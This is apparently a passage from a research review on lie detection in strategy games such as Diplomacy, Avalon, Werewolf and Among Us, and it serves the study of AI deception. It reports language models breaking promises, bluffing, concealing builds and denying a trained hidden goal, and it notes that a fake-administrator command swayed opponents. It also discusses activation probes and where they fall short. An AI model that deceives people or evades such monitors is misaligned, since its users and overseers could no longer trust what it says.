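Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, try to detect lies from what each side stands to gain. Their method, CTRL-D, first translates a message into a proposal, which lists the moves the sender wants from the recipient and the moves the sender promises in return. It then uses Cicero's estimates of future success to work out what would happen if either player did something else. The paper calls the method counterfactual reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning produced those estimates.

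Suppose Austria asks Italy to send its armies west and promises to leave the Italian border alone. Italy can expect to end up with this many supply centres:

| | Austria keeps its promise | Austria attacks Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Italy goes west | 8 | 3 |
| Italy keeps to its own plan | 6 | 5 |

Austria can expect 9 centres if it attacks after Italy has gone west, and 6 if it attacks while Italy keeps to its own plan. CTRL-D calculates three scores:

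- Bait is what the recipient gains by accepting if the promise is sincere, here 8 − 6 = 2.
- Switch is what the recipient loses if it accepts and the sender breaks the promise, here 8 − 3 = 5.
- Edge is what the sender gains when a recipient it is about to betray accepts, here 9 − 6 = 3.

A small neural network combines the three scores with a numerical representation of the message's wording and predicts whether the message is a lie. The researchers trained it on fewer than 2,000 messages from Peskov and colleagues' dataset and tested it on another 1,000, of which 80 were lies. For comparison, they gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, the same task and the moves that Cicero predicted for the sender.

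| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, asked whether the message is deceptive | 10% | 55% |
| Llama, comparing the proposal with the predicted moves | 15% | 7% |
| Peskov and colleagues' model | 26% | 17% |
| CTRL-D | 95% | 24% |
| CTRL-D, with translations corrected by hand | 96% | 30% |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies. Llama 3.1 8B, when asked directly, caught more than twice as many lies but also flagged 412 honest messages, often because it treated any difference from Cicero's prediction as a sign of deceit. Llama's result is weak evidence about language models in general, since much stronger models were available at the time.

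Twenty flags are also too few to measure CTRL-D's precision accurately, and it could plausibly be as low as 75 per cent. In a second test, on messages from Meta's much larger collection of games, CTRL-D flagged 1.4 per cent of messages. Reviewers who compared the promises with the senders' final moves judged 73 per cent of those flags correct. If about 5 per cent of these messages were lies, as in the first test, CTRL-D again caught roughly a fifth of the lies.

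Its one false alarm in the first test came when Germany made Russia an offer that Germany could have profited from betraying, but kept its word. The three scores measure how tempting a betrayal would be, much as Kott and Ownby recommended asking what an enemy would gain if a deception worked. An honest ally can also be in a tempting position, so the wording of the message is needed to tell an honest offer from a deceptive one.

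A liar who knew about CTRL-D could probably evade detection by being vague. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal that it could translate into moves. Keyword searches suggest that only about a third of the lies in the dataset concern specific moves. The rest include false excuses, professions of loyalty and withheld information. The method also needs a program that can judge the value of every position, as Cicero can in Diplomacy, and few real negotiations have such a program.

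Wongkamjan and colleagues want such warnings to make players stop and question a suspicious offer, but have not yet tested them on players. The closest experiment is in Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues' *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), in which players in a dozen games received Cicero's advice on moves and messages. The advice helped novices compete with experienced players, and reading it could help even when they did not follow it. The advice did not concern lies, though, and a warning about an ally may be harder to use well, since a false one could end a valuable alliance. Still, a warning that was right 73 per cent of the time would be much more reliable than the players' own suspicions.

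### Language models as players

Cicero needed special training for Diplomacy, but Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game from a written description of the board. They tracked the promises of four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises, and another checked them against the moves that followed.

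On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51 per cent, with Qwen3 and Mistral Small in between. These figures are not comparable with the 1 per cent or so in the Cicero games, which was a share of all messages. The rates varied greatly with the kind of promise:

| Promise | Share broken, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10–30% |
| To defend or not attack | 19–49% |
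| To join an attack | 60–78% |
| To support another player's unit | 66–76% |

Duffy and colleagues see signs of strategy here, because the models kept promises that required little sacrifice and broke those that would have limited their options. Incompetence could produce much the same pattern, since a model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing but has to write a correct order to support an ally. The game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders, and Duffy and colleagues report that support orders were often invalid. Their check also counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and GPT-4o's judgements were only moderately consistent.

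The count of broken promises used only messages and moves. To show that a model planned a betrayal, researchers would also need to know what it intended when it made the promise. They could compare its messages with the private diary that the software already gives each model.

Promises may also have restrained some models. OpenAI's o3 kept unusually good relations with the other players even as its army grew. It beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points when neither could send messages, but when both could, its lead was only 0.65 points, well within the margin of error. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies.

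*Age of LLM* (2026) describes 15 models playing a different game, a two-player strategy game in which they can message each other freely. Near the end of a match, 28 per cent of the losing side's messages contained threats it could not carry out. When the models were building a silo, they announced it only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for tanks. They may have been concealing the silos, but the paper cautions that they may just have forgotten to mention them. The bluffs are better evidence of deception, although a threat from a losing player is easy to doubt.

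Much less is known about whether language models can predict a betrayal. In one of Duffy and colleagues' experiments, every other power starts as Turkey's enemy, and the model playing Turkey has one round of negotiation to win them over. When the researchers told it to lie, it improved another power's attitude in 11 per cent of attempts. A fake administrator's command demanding obedience succeeded in 31 per cent. Mistral Small played all the targets, so the results may not apply to stronger models.

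The experiment also measured only changes in the targets' attitudes, so it can't distinguish a model that believed the lie from one that detected it but still preferred a truce. To test foresight directly, researchers could ask each model, before the moves are revealed, how likely each ally is to attack it, then compare those probabilities with the allies' actual moves.

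## Finding concealed roles in Avalon, Werewolf and Among Us

In Diplomacy, everyone can see which power each player controls, and only the players' intentions are secret. In a hidden-role game, most players don't know who is on their side. A minority know who their teammates are and try to hide their own roles, while the majority try to identify them. Researchers can give the same program either role, so they can test it at both deceiving and detecting deception.

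### How DeepRole infers roles in Avalon

In Avalon, two spies play against three members of the Resistance. The spies know each other's roles. In each round, a player proposes a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes openly. If a majority approves, each team member secretly chooses success or failure. Resistance members must choose success, and the mission fails if anyone chooses failure. The players learn how many team members chose failure, but not which ones.

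In Avalon, the spies win if three missions fail. If three succeed, the Resistance wins unless a spy called the Assassin then correctly guesses which player is Merlin, the Resistance member who knows who the spies are. Merlin therefore has to steer the Resistance without seeming to know who the spies are.

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepRole, a program that plays Avalon without conversation. It keeps a probability for each of the 60 ways to assign the roles. After every vote and mission, it rules out any assignment that contradicts what happened and updates the rest by Bayes' rule, based on how likely everyone's moves were under each one.

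Suppose Eve, an ordinary Resistance member, is playing with Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee. If she ignores the special roles, there are six possible pairs of spies. Ann and Ben go on a mission, and one of them chooses failure, so Cal and Dee can't both be the spies. If each spy on a mission chooses failure half the time, the other five pairs remain equally likely. Someone then proposes Ann, Cal and Eve for the next mission, and Dee votes in favour. Suppose a spy supports a team that includes the other spy 90 per cent of the time, and that Dee would otherwise support this team 30 per cent of the time. Her vote changes the probabilities as follows:

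| Pair of spies | After the mission | Chance of Dee's vote | After the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 20% | 30% | 14% |
| Ann and Cal | 20% | 30% | 14% |
| Ann and Dee | 20% | 90% | 43% |
| Ben and Cal | 20% | 30% | 14% |
| Ben and Dee | 20% | 30% | 14% |

The probability that Dee is a spy has risen from 40 to 57 per cent, although she has not been on a mission.

DeepRole gets the figures in the third column from the strategies it computes for every role, including spies trying to look loyal. Its inferences therefore allow for deception, but they assume that other players behave much as DeepRole would.

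DeepRole chooses its moves by counterfactual regret minimisation, as the poker programs do. Avalon has at least 10^56 situations that a player could tell apart, so DeepRole looks ahead only to the next proposal. From there, a neural network estimates how likely the Resistance is to win under each assignment of roles, given what an observer could infer about them. DeepRole works out a strategy for every role it might hold, not just its actual one. A vote that only a spy would cast reveals the spy and lowers its estimated chance of winning, so the strategy avoids such votes unless the benefit outweighs the exposure. This is closer to explicit deception planning than poker bluffing that results from regret minimisation alone, because the calculation includes what others could infer.

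Players have posted videos of games that show both sides of this reasoning. In one, Merlin repeatedly voted against teams that contained no spies, apparently to look ignorant, and the Resistance won. In another, a human Merlin kept proposing teams without spies, and DeepRole's Assassin identified him.

### DeepRole against people

Serrino and colleagues tested DeepRole on a website for Avalon enthusiasts. People knew which players were programs and could chat, while DeepRole sent no messages and ignored the ones it received. The table shows how often a fifth player won after joining four others:

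| Fifth player | Games | All roles | As Resistance | As spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole, with four people | 80 | 60.0% | 51.4% | 67.4% |
| A person, with four people | 1,675 | 48.1% | 40.3% | 59.7% |
| DeepRole, with four copies of itself | 7,500 | 46.9% | 34.4% | 65.6% |
| A person, with four copies of DeepRole | 1,451 | 38.8% | 25.6% | 57.8% |

DeepRole's 12-point lead in games with people is partly luck, because spies win more often and it was a spy in 43 of its 80 games, instead of the expected 32 or so. With the usual mix of roles, it would have won about 58 per cent of its games and led by about 10 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

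The games with four copies of DeepRole provide much firmer evidence. In those games, DeepRole did better than people by 8 points as a spy and 9 as a Resistance member, so its advantage was about the same in concealing a role as in finding one. But a person playing with four silent programs can't persuade anyone or question a suspect, and people may be strongest at those skills.

### Language models in Werewolf and Mafia

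Language models can take part in the conversation that DeepRole ignored. *AVCORP* (2026) covers several studies of them in Avalon. Two of these studies raised the models' win rates, one by making them reason repeatedly about the other players and the other by using tree search. *AVCORP* also notes a shortage of data that links deceptive tactics to the reasoning behind them.

More papers study Werewolf. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), eight models play as two werewolves, four villagers, a Seer who learns one player's role each night and a Doctor who protects one player each night. The werewolves kill someone every night, and every day the players debate and vote on whom to exile. The werewolves won 70 of 100 games, the villagers won 10 and the other 20 had no winner.

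A high win rate for the werewolves does not by itself show skilful lying. They would win about 77 per cent of games if nobody spoke, the villagers exiled a random player each day, and the Seer and Doctor did nothing.

The players' suspicions also failed to distinguish werewolves from the Seer, the villagers' most useful ally. On average, 60 per cent of observers judged a werewolf's statement deceptive, compared with 62 per cent for the Seer's and 50 per cent for a villager's. The overall detection accuracy of 52 per cent is harder to interpret, because the speakers labelled which of their own statements were deceptive. Villagers gave that label to 71 per cent of their statements and werewolves to 76 per cent, although the paper's abstract gives the werewolves' figure as 31 per cent.

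*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) gets a cleaner measure by reducing Mafia, another name for Werewolf, to a single decision. The four players are a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. During the only night, the mafioso kills a villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and then vote on whom to arrest. The detective and the mafioso normally vote for each other, so the remaining villager decides the game.

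Ten models played 14,000 games in various combinations. Costa and Vicente fitted the results with the formula

log-odds of a mafia win = v × (m − d)

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If the detective is ahead by 1, the mafia wins 27 per cent of games when v is 1 and 12 per cent when v is 2. The formula predicted the win rates of combinations left out of the fitting quite well, with 77 per cent less squared error than a prediction of 50 per cent every time.

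Costa and Vicente call v the villager's detection ability, but a higher v hurts the villager when the mafioso is the more convincing speaker. If the mafioso is ahead by 1, raising v from 1 to 2 raises the mafia's win rate from 73 to 88 per cent. An actual ability to detect lies would help the villager against good liars too.

Grok 3 Mini identified the mafioso 85.7 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6 per cent, about the same as tossing a coin. In one game, the detective, Diana, announced that Bob was the mafioso. Bob called her claim suspiciously convenient. Since the victim is always a villager, either Diana or Bob had to be the detective, and only Diana said she was. Claude Sonnet 4 still voted to arrest her. Other players may persuade a language model to abandon a simple deduction, whereas DeepRole automatically rules out impossible role assignments.

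Even in this small game, the mafia can win without deceiving anyone. Llama 3.1 8B, playing the detective, did not reveal its role in 69.9 per cent of games, which left the villager with little information.

### Whether models improve faster at deceiving

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that models improve faster at deceiving than at detecting deception. The largest test of this idea uses Among Us, in which crewmates carry out tasks around a spaceship while impostors secretly kill them. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the players talk and vote on whom to eject.

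Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 text-based games of *Among Us* with 18 models, each with five crewmates and two impostors. They gave each model an Elo rating for deception, based on its results as an impostor, and another for detection, based on its results as a crewmate. For example, an impostor rated 1,600 should beat crewmates with an average rating of 1,500 in 64 per cent of games. A win would add about 12 points to the impostor's rating, and a loss would subtract about 20.

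Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 had much higher deception ratings than other models, but were no better as crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier models are improving more at deceiving than at detecting deception.

The method of measuring detection could have produced much of this pattern. Crewmates can win by finishing their tasks, without identifying anyone, and impostors can win by surviving until time runs out. A model is also one of two impostors but only one of five crewmates, so its skill affects the result less when it is a crewmate. This would narrow the range of detection ratings even if the models differed as much at detecting as at deceiving, and the detection ratings do cover a narrower range than the deception ratings.

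*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of mixed teams by having one model control both impostors and another control all six crewmates, in a version of Among Us built in Minecraft. Twelve models played every pairing, in 1,152 matches. Their win rates as impostors ranged from 36.5 per cent to Gemini 3 Flash's 70.8 per cent. Models that did well as impostors also tended to do well as crewmates (a correlation of 0.71), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that detection is falling behind.

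However, Ahn and colleagues did not measure detection directly either. In 192 earlier matches between copies of the same model, crewmates won 105 times, 98 by completing their missions and only 7 by voting out the impostors. The correlation may therefore mean only that capable models are better at moving around and getting things done, whichever side they are on.

The reduced Mafia game measures detection, since the villager has no other way to win. Small models often beat larger ones at detecting in this game, but the results cover only ten models at one point in time, so they can't show whether deception is improving faster than detection. Researchers could test each new generation of deceivers against a fixed group of detectors, and each new generation of detectors against a fixed group of deceivers. Ratings within a single pool can't measure how fast each ability improves, because they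 would stay the same if both improved equally.

### Evidence from words and actions

Different roles give players different things to talk about, which is a problem for a detector that relies on what they say. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of models playing Werewolf in Chinese, calls this the "role-topic confound". A Seer who reports an investigation will sound different from a werewolf even if both are telling the truth. Five judges told the two sides apart better than chance, but the study did not find that they were responding to deception itself.

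Players can also mislead without saying anything false. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), impostors in Among Us relied more on equivocation than on outright lies, so a detector that only checked their statements against the facts would miss much of their deception.

Actions can be more revealing than statements because they are harder to fake without giving something up. A spy in Avalon who always lets missions succeed looks loyal but helps the Resistance win. In Among Us, an impostor can stand at a task and pretend to do it, which is simulation, or kill only when nobody is watching, which is dissimulation.

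Ahn and colleagues used a language model to label 23 kinds of deception in their 192 matches. Avoiding witnesses when killing correlated most strongly with impostor wins (0.43), followed by fleeing after a kill (0.41). False alibis had almost no correlation (−0.02). They conclude that silent deception matters more than talk, but impostors win mainly by killing, so the number of careful kills partly measures how close they are to winning. Faking tasks is a better test because it doesn't directly help impostors win. The three best impostor models faked tasks 12.6 times per game, and the three worst 1.9 times. Across the 192 matches, though, faking tasks had a slightly negative correlation with winning (−0.07), so strong models may do it more often without winning because of it.

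Impostors with only a first-person view made no kills in ten games, so Ahn and colleagues gave both sides a map showing everyone's last known position. Their game is therefore a poor guide to how well models would notice suspicious movements without one.

### Reading a model's activations

When the speaker is a program, researchers can sometimes examine its internal workings. A language model represents each piece of text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability of deception. With only two activations, 1.0 and 0.3, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of −0.5, the total is 2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2, which converts to a probability of 77 per cent. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on examples they have already labelled honest or dishonest.

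Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's probes read 5,120 numbers at a time from the middle of Phi-4, a Microsoft model whose internals anyone can inspect. The researchers trained one probe on contrasting examples from earlier research unrelated to Among Us, then tested it on the game. They report its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive item scores above a randomly chosen honest one (0.5 for guessing).

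| Text given to the model | All actions | Speech only |
|---|---|---|
| The action or speech alone | 0.653 | 0.984 |
| Plus the player's written reasoning | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Plus the current state of the game | 0.938 | 0.967 |
| Plus the player's instructions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The perfect scores in the last row mean little because the player's instructions state whether it is an impostor. The first row, which is more informative, shows that the probe was very good at recognising deceptive speech but poor on actions in general. Most of those actions (77 per cent) were silent, and a command to walk to another room, for example, contains few signs of its purpose.

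Even the score of 0.984 may come from recognizing how impostors talk rather than what the speaker intends. The test apparently gave the model only the words of the speech, without the reasoning or instructions behind them. If so, an observer could get the same score by running an opponent's public statements through a copy of Phi-4. The probe would then risk confusing role with deception, as any other method that relies on language does.

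The label "deceptive" also closely matched the label "impostor". When Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested the same probe on lying alone, its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.941. A probe trained on the game scored 1.000 for deception but 0.863 for lying. Impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust, so a probe that mainly recognises impostors would produce this difference. The probes also reacted to harmless uses of words such as "suspicion".

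Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, provide stronger evidence that activations contain information the words do not. They trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the speaker knowingly said something false. Some of the transcripts came from games run with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's software. They then tested a probe on two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have it, so identical denials were a lie from one model and true from the other, and no reader could have told which from the transcripts. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the lies and 3 per cent of the honest denials.

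A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. Set to raise false alarms on 2 per cent of ordinary turns, it caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive sessions, and at 1 per cent it caught only 18.9 per cent. At the 2 per cent rate, an honest session of 20 turns would have about a one in three chance of raising at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent.

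Probes are most useful to a developer monitoring its own model. A player facing a rival's program will seldom have access to its activations and can only run its words through another model, as *AgentDecept* did with transcripts from Gemini. This loses the advantage Hollinsworth and colleagues demonstrated. A developer's own model may also become harder to read, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso leave open whether simple probes would still work on models that are better at deceiving.

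### Deceiving because the rules require it

An impostor has to deceive to win, so these games measure whether a model can deceive when given a reason, not how often it would otherwise do so. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso make this distinction themselves. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), which adds a Jester to the usual roles, found that how often models deceived depended mostly on their assigned roles. A detector trained on such games might learn to recognise a model playing a villain but miss one that deceives a user without being assigned a deceptive role.

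Models' training data probably also includes discussions of these games. An impostor that fakes a task or accuses its accuser may be repeating a well-known tactic instead of working out what the others believe. Changing the names wouldn't fully solve this, since a model could still recognise the rules. A new game with unfamiliar incentives would be a better test of planning.

Language models are also hard to compare with people in these games. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) points out that models in Mafia usually speak in a fixed sequence, whereas people can speak or stay silent whenever they like. Other players can therefore treat a person's silence as suspicious, but they learn nothing from the silence of a model that has to wait its turn.

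A win doesn't show that anyone was deceived, but researchers can test for deception more directly by measuring changes in belief. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures what observers in Werewolf believe about the accuser and the accused before and after each accusation. If a werewolf's false accusation makes observers more suspicious of an innocent villager, it has deceived them even if the werewolf later loses. If the werewolf wins but the observers' beliefs didn't change, the accusation didn't contribute to the win.
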